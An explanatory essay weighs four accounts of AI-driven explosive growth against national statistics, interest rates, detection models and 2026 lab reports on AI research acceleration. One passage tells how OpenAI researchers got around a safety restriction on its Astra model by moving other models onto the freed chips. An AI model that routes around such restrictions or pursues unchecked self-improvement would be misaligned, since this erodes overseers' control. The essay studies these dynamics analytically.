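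Once machines replace labour, it becomes harder to answer the objection that growth needs consumers. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, which explains Binder's method in more detail, asked who would be "buying a car every other day". Another compared the economy to automated factories on an alien planet, which could double every month whether or not the native animals wanted the products. States could also compete in an arms race, which has no natural limit. These replies show that machines could keep multiplying without consumers, but not that anyone would want them to. They also concern physical output, whereas GDP values goods at what buyers will pay, so GDP could grow much more slowly than the number of machines.

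The arms race most closely resembles Land's circuit that grows in order to grow, though each government would have its own reason to continue. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation could prevent explosive growth, but probably only if the whole world coordinated for a long time. Binder doubts such coordination would succeed, since any country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer and better armed than its neighbours.

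### Energy and materials

Rapid growth would use up the best mineral deposits and force mines to dig deeper for poorer ore. The effect on growth would be small because mining accounts for only about 1% of US output. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* estimates that mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc would need two to three times as much capital per tonne over the first several doublings. That would lower the maximum growth rate from 0.79 to about 0.77 a year and lengthen the doubling time by roughly a week.

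Oil is a tighter limit, because building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of what remains. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. Solar and nuclear power avoid these problems, but their doubling times are longer because both require more capital for the same energy.

Chips may be scarcer than fuel. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* argued that the most advanced chip factories are so complex and slow to build that more money might not expand them fast enough. The reply was that chips are a small part of the capital needed by an economy designed to grow quickly, so it could start building chip factories earlier. That works for such an economy, but it doesn't show how fast today's economy could expand its chip supply.

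The final limit is heat, because Earth would become uninhabitable if people generated much more energy on it than it receives from the sun. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could run about 100 trillion humanoid robots, if each used as much power as a human body. Companies have made fewer than 100,000 so far, which leaves room for about 30 doublings.

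## What does each account predict that the others do not?

If robots and factories double in number every year, that could fit all four accounts of runaway growth. The accounts differ more on what should happen first, such as which part of the economy speeds up and whether growth rises gradually or jumps. In the capital-feedback column below, "if sharpened" marks predictions from economists' models of capital rather than from Land, who gives no figures.

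| | Capital feedback | Hyperbolic growth | Growth modes | Intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path of the growth rate | No distinct prediction | Climbs as the economy gets larger | Stays level, then moves to a much higher level | AI progress accelerates while the wider economy may grow as usual |
| What acceleration depends on | Reinvestment; if sharpened, also machines that easily replace labour and keep improving | More people having more ideas | A new way of growing that spreads | AI doing the research, with a returns ratio above 1 |
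| Where it appears first | If sharpened, in industries that make machines with few workers | In the economy as a whole | In a small, fast-growing sector | In AI research |
| Capital share | If sharpened, rises towards 100% | No prediction | No prediction | Changes little until AI replaces workers elsewhere |
| Share of output reinvested | Rises | Need not change | No prediction | Need not rise if software alone improves |
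| Interest rates | If sharpened, rise with the return on capital | Rise gradually with expected growth | Jump when investors expect a new mode | Rise when investors expect very fast growth or extinction |
| Effect of a falling population | If sharpened, small once machines replace workers | Slows or ends acceleration | No direct effect | Small once AI does the research |
| What would stop it | Rival powers agreeing to hold back | Fewer people, or ideas that get harder to find too quickly | The lack of anything to start a new mode | A returns ratio below 1, or too few chips for experiments |

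### Growth, people and investment

Suppose world output is growing by 3% a year and then doubles three times. With Roodman's estimated exponent, growth should reach 4.4% after the first doubling, 6.4% after the second and 9.4% after the third. In the growth-mode account, growth should stay near 3% until a new mode begins and then rise far above 9%. In an intelligence explosion, AI software could improve a thousandfold before world output had doubled once. Land's essays are consistent with any of these paths.

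A falling population would help show whether growth depends on people or on machines. Suppose technology is improving by 1.5% a year when the number of researchers begins to shrink by 1% a year. With β at 3.4, the estimate for the US economy, and λ at 1, the ideas production function implies that technology would improve by only about another 70%, however long the remaining researchers kept working. If AI systems did the research, the number of people would no longer affect this calculation. Growth that accelerated while the number of human researchers fell would therefore be evidence that machines were the cause, but it wouldn't show whether they mattered as capital or as researchers.

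The share of output that people reinvest could help distinguish those two possibilities. If competition forces firms to put their profits into better equipment, as Lê argues, that share should rise as the loop strengthens. Likewise, only the world's wealth limits investment in the fast mode of Hanson's model. An explosion in software alone does not require the share to rise, because it can run on a fixed stock of chips. But a high investment rate does not by itself confirm the capital-feedback account, since the Soviet Union also had one.

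Even an enormous change in production might not appear in measured growth. Statisticians calculate growth in real consumption by weighting the growth of each good by its share of spending. Suppose robots double the output of manufactured goods every year, but those goods become so cheap that they account for only 1% of spending. If everything else grows by 2%, measured growth is about 3%. Trammell argues that self-replicating robots could make prosperity explode without GDP exploding, or the reverse.

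### Nordhaus's model

The economist William Nordhaus built the clearest testable model of growth through capital. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021) looks in US data for signs of runaway growth, which it calls a singularity. The model's two inputs are information capital, such as computers and software, and labour, which Nordhaus groups with all other capital.

In his main example the number of workers stays constant, information capital gets 10% better every year, and the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs is 1.25. Because the elasticity is above 1, information capital accounts for a growing share of production as it improves. Eventually labour hardly matters, and output is close to cAK, where K is the quantity of information capital, A is its quality and c is a constant. Output then grows at the rate

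h + sY/K

where h is the 10% improvement in quality, s is the share of output that people save, and Y is output. The second term is the growth of the capital stock. It keeps rising because better machines produce more output per unit of K, and people can invest part of that output in more machines. If the second term starts at 10%, output grows by 20% a year. Seven years later the second term has doubled and output grows by 30%, and after another seven years it grows by 50%.

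In the simulation, growth takes about 70 years to become extremely fast. Labour's share of income shrinks towards zero, but wages are growing by 200% a year in year 80, because even a tiny share of an enormous output is a lot. As Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out, the economy accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes.

Growth in this model is superexponential, but output remains finite at every date, so there is no mathematical singularity. Nordhaus uses "singularity" to mean growth above 20% a year. If the elasticity were 1, growth would settle at a steady rate. If it were below 1, growth in output per person would fall towards zero no matter how fast computers improved, because production would still need labour and materials.

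Nordhaus's model supplies numbers that the capital-feedback account lacks, but it leaves out half of Land's loop. In the model, higher output pays for more computers, but their quality improves at a fixed rate set outside the model. A model closer to Land's thesis would also have to represent how profits produce those improvements.

### Six tests

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* lists the six tests of this route to fast growth in Nordhaus's published paper. Nordhaus (2017), an earlier draft, gives five tests in the text but six in the summary table, which adds one for mismeasurement. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion, describes an older list that included falling prices for capital goods and rising wage growth. One participant counts seven tests, because Nordhaus also checks whether consumers are shifting their spending towards fast-improving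 products. That shift could raise growth only to the rate of the fastest-growing sector, so it could not produce a singularity.

The reasoning behind the six tests is as follows:

1. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour should be above 1, or labour will eventually hold growth back.
2. Productivity growth should rise. This is the most direct sign, but a rise could have many other causes.
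3. The capital share should rise towards 100% as machines replace labour.
4. Capital should grow faster than output, and by an increasing margin.
5. Information capital should become a larger part of all capital.
6. Productivity growth that official statistics miss should be increasing. If firms' computers were improving faster than the statistics record, productivity should rise quickly in the industries that use them.

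The fourth test is the least reliable. Once output is proportional to AK, the ratio of capital to output stops rising even if capital is adjusted for improvements in quality, and it falls if capital isn't adjusted. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab leaves this test out of its list for a similar reason. Some kinds of capital may accumulate before automation raises output much, but each unit of capital should eventually produce more.

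It adds a measure that would suit the capital-feedback account better, the share of a product's price that goes to capital across the whole supply chain. Suppose 30% of a robot's price goes to the maker's workers, 30% to the owners of its factory and 40% to parts suppliers. If the suppliers divide their receipts equally between labour and capital, capital's total share is 50%. A figure of 100% would mean that machines could make the product, its parts and the machines that make them without paid labour. The economy's overall capital share could rise because of higher housing rents, whereas this measure can show how close a particular production loop is to running without paid labour.

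### Would the signs appear in time?

According to the introduction to the published article, the tests can give early warning. This is partly true of Nordhaus's own model. With an elasticity of 1.25, capital's share rises from a third to a half after a 32-fold increase in effective capital per worker. It reaches 80% only after an increase of about 33,000-fold, around the point where growth passes 20% a year in the simulation. The capital share would therefore drift upwards for decades before growth took off.

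Nordhaus's third test uses the share of income from all capital, including housing, while the model's share covers only information capital. A rise in the overall share could therefore have little to do with information capital. If information capital's share started at 5%, effective information capital per worker would have to increase about 2.5 billion-fold for that share to reach 80%.

An intelligence explosion might give no such warning. AI research would speed up first, and the capital share would change only after AI had replaced workers in many other jobs. In the central case of Chan and colleagues, progress becomes more than ten times as fast in about 17 months, so annual statistics would not cover two full years. Unchanged national statistics are good evidence that the economy has not taken off, but weak evidence about what will happen inside AI companies the following year.

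One participant in the forum discussion argued against dismissing slow growth altogether, because past acceleration seems to have come in runs, so a period of stagnation makes further stagnation more likely for a while. The participant also thought that Nordhaus's data covered too short a period and that his model relied on too strong an assumption about what technological change would look like.

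### What interest rates could reveal

Financial markets might react before growth changes. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose watching long-term real interest rates, the returns on loans after inflation. As in Hanson's model, people who expect to be richer later save less, and so do people who expect to die. Borrowers then have to offer a higher return. Long-term real rates should therefore rise if investors expect AI to bring growth of more than 30% a year or to cause human extinction.

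Chow and colleagues support the argument with data on inflation-linked bonds from four countries and surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. Higher expected growth went with higher long-term real interest rates. They use long-term rates because high rates can slow growth over a few years, which hides the relationship. Share prices are harder to interpret because faster growth would increase future profits, but higher interest rates would reduce their present value, and extinction would make the shares worthless. In *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, Klein (2026) also argues from the productivity boom of the 1990s that a sustained productivity boost from new technology should come with higher real rates.

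Expecting explosive growth raises long-term interest rates much more when investors are confident of it. Suppose savers want 1% a year for waiting, plus one percentage point for each point of growth in their consumption. If they expect growth to stay at 2%, the real rate on a 30-year loan is 3%. If they are certain that growth will jump to 30% in ten years, the rate is nearly 22%. The rate is about 5.3% if they give the jump a 50% chance, and only about 3.4% if they give it a 10% chance. Repayment is worth almost nothing to lenders who will be extremely rich, but a 10% chance of becoming that rich reduces the value of the loan by only about a tenth. A low rate is therefore strong evidence against investors being confident of explosive growth, but weak evidence against their giving it a 10% chance.

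In the forum post that first set out the argument, Chow and colleagues accept that low rates have two possible explanations. Investors may be right that transformative AI is decades away, or they may be badly underestimating how soon it will come.

Critics also question the link between growth and saving. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth can take different forms, and that new goods can give people a reason to save even if they expect to be rich. A treatment that added decades to life might be worth saving for. A commenter on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* replies that new goods have historically slowed the decline in the value of extra consumption as people get richer, but have not reversed it. If so, low rates would still be evidence that most investors don't expect transformative AI soon.

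Other effects could push interest rates down even if investors expected faster growth. Andrews and Farboodi list several in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026), where they try to explain why bond yields fell around AI releases. The gains might go to wealthy households that save most of their income, or uncertainty about AI might lead people to save more as a precaution. Faster growth might also improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer.

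Rates could also rise for reasons other than expected growth or extinction. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which each household's share of future AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. In the model, households compete for that wealth, which raises interest rates beforehand. Even a clear signal from interest rates would show only what investors expect, and any of the four accounts could give them reason to expect fast growth.

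### How soon could anyone detect acceleration?

Observers could also look for acceleration in AI research itself. Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements an observer must see to distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth. In their model, improvements arrive at random times, and each multiplies AI capability by the same factor. If growth is steady, the average wait between improvements stays constant. If it is accelerating, each improvement raises the logarithm of the arrival rate by a fixed amount, ℓ.

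If each improvement doubles capability, the central values from Chan and colleagues give ℓ = (λ − β) ln 2 = 0.27. The average wait for an improvement then falls from 4.5 months to 3.4 and then 2.6. But individual waits vary widely. Even if growth were steady, about 44% of them would be shorter than 2.6 months, so a few quick improvements in a row would be weak evidence that growth is accelerating.

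Li and colleagues let the observer make each kind of mistake, a false alarm or a missed acceleration, at most 5% of the time. When ℓ is small, the number of improvements needed is approximately

3.2 × ℓ^(−2/3)

The −2/3 power comes from how evidence accumulates. After k improvements, the logarithm of the arrival rate differs from the steady case by kℓ, and the evidence from the next wait is proportional to the square of that difference. Over n waits, the total evidence is proportional to ℓ²n³, so keeping it constant requires n to be proportional to ℓ^(−2/3). If ℓ is an eighth as large, the observer needs four times as many improvements for the same evidence.

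The exact results, with the same values of λ and β, are:

| Each improvement raises capability by | Improvements needed | Expected time to a decision | Expected time left | Share of the initially expected time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months | 60% |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months | 33% |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months | 9% |
| 900% | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months | 1% |

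If each improvement is a doubling, the observer decides only after progress has become more than ten times as fast. If the improvements are smaller, the observer needs to see more of them but can decide much earlier. A company that sees every small gain in its own research should therefore be able to decide earlier than outsiders who see only major releases.

These conditions favour the observer, who sees every improvement, knows when it arrived, and knows both the original rate and the exact value of ℓ to look for. The improvements are all the same size, and acceleration begins with the first one on record. The observer also decides only once, whereas repeating the test after every improvement would raise more false alarms. Li and colleagues suggest, but haven't proved, that an observer who didn't know the original rate might need about 1.6 times as many improvements when ℓ is small. If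 ℓ could be arbitrarily close to zero, no fixed number of improvements would be enough to detect every possible acceleration.

Real improvements are also harder to count. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by one of its AI systems, then withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. Many of the others were variations on related results, so counting manuscripts would not give the number of separate ideas. But a real observer might have evidence that the model leaves out, such as experiments that vary the number of AI researchers.

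The test also compares only two possibilities. If the average wait halved once and then stayed constant, as it might at the start of a new growth mode, the early data could look like continuing acceleration. An observer would need later data to see whether the waits kept shortening. The "time left" columns also assume instant feedback, because with a fixed delay there would be no date of infinity.

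### Observations that would count against each account

Once its defenders have fixed which institutions count as capital, three observations would damage the capital-feedback account:

- Machines make nearly everything that goes into other machines, and their owners reinvest most of the output, but growth does not speed up.
- Rival governments agree to restrict investment in AI, and the restrictions hold for decades.
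- A public programme builds the first self-improving AI without competing investors or firms.

The evidence against the hyperbolic-growth account would be stronger if world output doubled twice more without growth speeding up, since Roodman's exponent implies that the growth rate should more than double over that period. Better records of the farming era could also count against the account if they showed that the growth rate within each region did not rise as the population grew.

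The growth-mode account would be less plausible if the growth rate kept rising through five or six doublings instead of settling at a new level. It would also be less plausible if most industries began to accelerate at the same time, because a new mode should start as a small, fast-growing part of the economy.

The most direct test of the intelligence-explosion account would come after AI had taken over nearly all the research at a leading company. If the company's chips stayed fixed and each doubling in software efficiency took longer than the last, its returns ratio would probably be below 1. A tenfold increase in AI researchers that barely changed the pace of progress would also count against an explosion, especially if extra chips for experiments did speed it up. These results would be more convincing if they held across several companies, since companies also learn from one another.

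## Which of the predicted signs are visible in the data?

US national statistics show a boom in AI investment but little sign of faster growth. Signs of acceleration are stronger inside AI companies, though the companies' reports conflict and much of the evidence is confidential.

### The national accounts

Nordhaus concluded from his tests that an economic singularity was not near. Most of the signs were missing from US data, although capital's share of income had begun to rise. More recent figures give a similar picture:

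| Predicted sign | Recent reading | Visible? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines easily replace labour (elasticity above 1) | Estimates run from about 0.3 to 1.25 | Doubtful |
| Productivity growth rises | 0.8% in 2025, compared with 0.5% a year after 2010 and about 2% in the early 1950s | Barely |
| The capital share rises | Labour's share of US business output was about 54% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since 1947 | Yes, slowly |
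| Capital grows faster than output | Capital grew by a little under 2% in 2025 and output by 2.6% | No |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | The world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year | Probably |
| Computer-using firms have gains that statistics miss | Nine in ten executives report no effect of AI on their firm's productivity | No |

The productivity and labour-share figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Productivity growth often changes by more than 0.3 percentage points from one year to the next, so the figure for 2025 is weak evidence that the trend has changed. The comparison of capital with output is rough, because the capital figure includes housing but the output figure covers only private business.

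The falling labour share fits the sharpened version of the capital-feedback account best. But the decline began around 2000, long before AI could do much paid work, so AI can't have started it.

The last two rows use figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected. Epoch AI estimated the growth in computing power. Computing prices are also falling fast while wages are not, which should lead firms to replace workers with computers wherever they can. So far few firms have noticed a benefit. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed more than 5,000 executives, who on average expected AI to raise their firm's productivity by only 1.4% over the next three years.

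A small sector that grows several-fold a year while the overall economy hardly changes could be the start of a new growth mode or of an intelligence explosion. This pattern fits the hyperbolic-growth account less well, because the economy as a whole has not sped up.

### Who pays for the boom?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025. That is a little over 1% of US output, although some of the money went abroad or to purposes other than AI.

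Investment in data centres can raise measured growth without any acceleration in the underlying economy. If spending on them rises from 1% to 2% of output in a year, that year's growth rises by up to one percentage point, depending on how much the builders import. If spending then stays at 2%, this boost to growth ends. Any lasting gain must come from what the data centres produce. An addition of $400 billion is about 0.6% of US private fixed assets. With a capital share of one-third, that much ordinary capital would raise output by only 0.2%.

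The boom also can't continue at its recent pace for long. If the four companies' spending doubled every year, within four years it would exceed the 2025 total for all US private investment. Local opposition also constrains the boom. According to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite, developers cancelled at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

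Land's circuit requires sales to pay for the next round of machines, and AI companies' sales are growing quickly. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of this acceleration comes from a change in the mix of companies. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it, much as in Hanson's growth modes.

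AI developers' revenue doesn't yet pay for their expansion, and most of their money still comes from investors. *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’* quotes Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer, calling recursive self-improvement a "key part of the investment thesis". Sekhon also warned of an "air pocket", a period in which companies spend heavily without a matching return. For now, the economic feedback loop depends on investors' belief that recursive self-improvement will follow.

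That belief weakened in the autumn of 2026. An index of chip companies' shares fell by a quarter over October and November, according to the financial news site 24/7 Wall St. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares, but companies can still invest their profits or borrow. Later investment figures will show whether the loop has lost much of its funding. A prolonged cut in investment would weaken the capital-feedback account most, since an explosion in software alone could run on chips that companies already own.

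Bond yields don't suggest that investors are confident of explosive growth either. Thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded roughly 2.5% at the end of 2025. In the earlier example of savers' behaviour, an even chance of explosive growth in ten years pushed the interest rate above 5%, but a one-in-ten chance barely moved it. Investors could therefore still believe the chance is about one in ten.

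### How strong is the loop in AI research?

National statistics would probably miss the start of an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues therefore try to measure the research loop directly, as the product of three effects:

- how much extra research effort improves the efficiency of AI software
- how much more efficient software raises AI capability
- how much greater capability adds to research effort

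If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even without more people or chips from outside. The first effect is the returns ratio r, which is set at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the statistical model behind the index, which uses test results to place AI systems and tests on a single scale. Across systems, three times as much training compute goes with a score about 7 points higher. Cunningham and colleagues assume that tripling software efficiency raises the score by the same amount.

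The 15% threshold follows from these two numbers. Tripling software efficiency raises capability by 7 points. With r at 1, research effort must also triple, or the next tripling of efficiency will take longer than the last. Each of the 7 points must therefore add about 15% to research effort, measured in logarithms.

To estimate the actual effect, they compare two Anthropic models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since said in a survey that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than tenfold gain.

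The 9% figure is probably too high as an average. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and the technical workers METR surveyed reported gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold, which would give 2% to 4% per point. Engineers' work is also only one input to research. If labour accounts for a third of the total, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, making it four times as productive would raise research effort by about 60%, or 3% per point.

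But the effect could also have risen recently without the average showing it. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last 8 points, the effect over those points would be about 17%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is increasing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The threshold is just as uncertain. They cite several estimates of how fast software efficiency improves, and each implies a different threshold if research inputs still triple every year:

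| Yearly gain in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training of small models | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training of the largest models | 18% |
| 3-fold | Initial training (the value they use) | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages of development, newer estimate | 7% |

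With the newest estimate, an effect of 9% would be enough to cross the threshold. However, research inputs may have grown faster than threefold recently, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The calibration therefore shows what to measure, but it can't establish which side of the threshold AI research is on.

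Even a result above the threshold might reflect only a temporary acceleration. Suppose half of an AI system's computation goes to a component that AI can improve and half to one that it can't. Even if AI reduced the first half to nothing, the system would be only twice as efficient, and further progress would depend on the other component.

### What the laboratories report

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how quickly its researchers have taken up AI agents. Until June 2026, agents ran for fewer hours in total than the research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth of users were using more than $7,000.

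The 3.1 figure measures running time, and an agent can run all day without producing anything useful. Li and colleagues point out that the figure measures neither effective research labour nor the returns ratio. If an agent's day were as valuable as a person's, the labour supply would be 4.1 times as large. With labour again at a third of the research input, research effort would still rise only about 1.6-fold.

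OpenAI also reports that each active experimenter ran a record number of experiments in August, but its supply of chips had grown too. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI believes the agents are speeding up research meaningfully, though probably by less than its usage figures might suggest.

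Safety restrictions at OpenAI were a small test of how the loop responds to restraint. In July, OpenAI shut down its shared training service, and the computing power used for one type of training fell sharply. In August, it limited the use of its Astra model, and the computing power used for that type of training on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Researchers then moved other models onto the chips, which made up for about 85% of the drop. They got around the restriction on one model much more easily than the one that applied to all models, which fits Land's view that restraint requires coordination.

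Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) is more cautious, and finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. Some parts of the work are becoming automated, but the technology news site Decrypt reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

In an interview on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to say something different when he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He was talking about AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

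AI could be a major factor in recent gains without making progress any faster than before if it supplies much of the extra research effort that steady progress now requires. That would be evidence of a feedback loop, but not of one strong enough to run away.

The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and about fifteen staff interviews over eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises its finding that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast on its version of the Epoch index as they had over the previous year and a half. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

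METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. If so, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. But the estimate of the overall speed-up falls from 1.9 to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Outsiders can't easily check the conclusions, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

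Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this speed-up, which is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much and AI is a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra notes that Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

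In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. He says a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but that extrapolation assumes the speed-up compounds. A single doubling of the pace would also fit a temporary spurt or a one-time move to a faster steady rate, as in the growth-mode account. Anthropic's staff and chips also changed, so the speed-up does not show that progress would keep accelerating if they were held constant.

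### Tests of AI research ability

Public competitions provide evidence that doesn't depend on company data. *How much has discovery accelerated? (2026)*, a METR note, examines records for improving algorithms. They include records from nanoGPT, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and from a similar contest for an image classifier. AI contributed to records in both contests, but neither shows a clear change in the rate of progress. The note does find faster discovery in mathematics and in the search for security flaws.

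This fits poorly with the intelligence-explosion account, because improving algorithms is the part of research that feeds back into AI. The note calls the result somewhat puzzling because Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported in January that a simple AI method beat the best known solution on all five optimisation problems they tried. One possible explanation is diminishing returns, with AI quickly finding the improvements that are easy for it and then slowing down. Small public contests may also miss advances that companies keep secret or that matter only for large models.

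AI performs well but unevenly in tests of individual tasks. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI built with METR, AI works alone for up to several weeks to recreate existing programs from scratch. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best model had scored 56% by July. Cunningham and colleagues review companies' own tests, in which AI usually beats people who have 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but often fails at complex debugging. In another test, Anthropic's Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

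In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues report that some observers see the growing use of AI in research as a step towards full automation, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing tools. Most available tests can't settle this disagreement. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that these tests concentrate on software engineering and largely leave out how researchers generate ideas and decide which to pursue.

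One proposed measure is the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than staff, which applies Nordhaus's capital-share test to a single laboratory. Computing already accounts for most of this spending, but it is mainly used to run experiments rather than to replace researchers. The share spent on AI agents would be more informative, but companies do not publish it.
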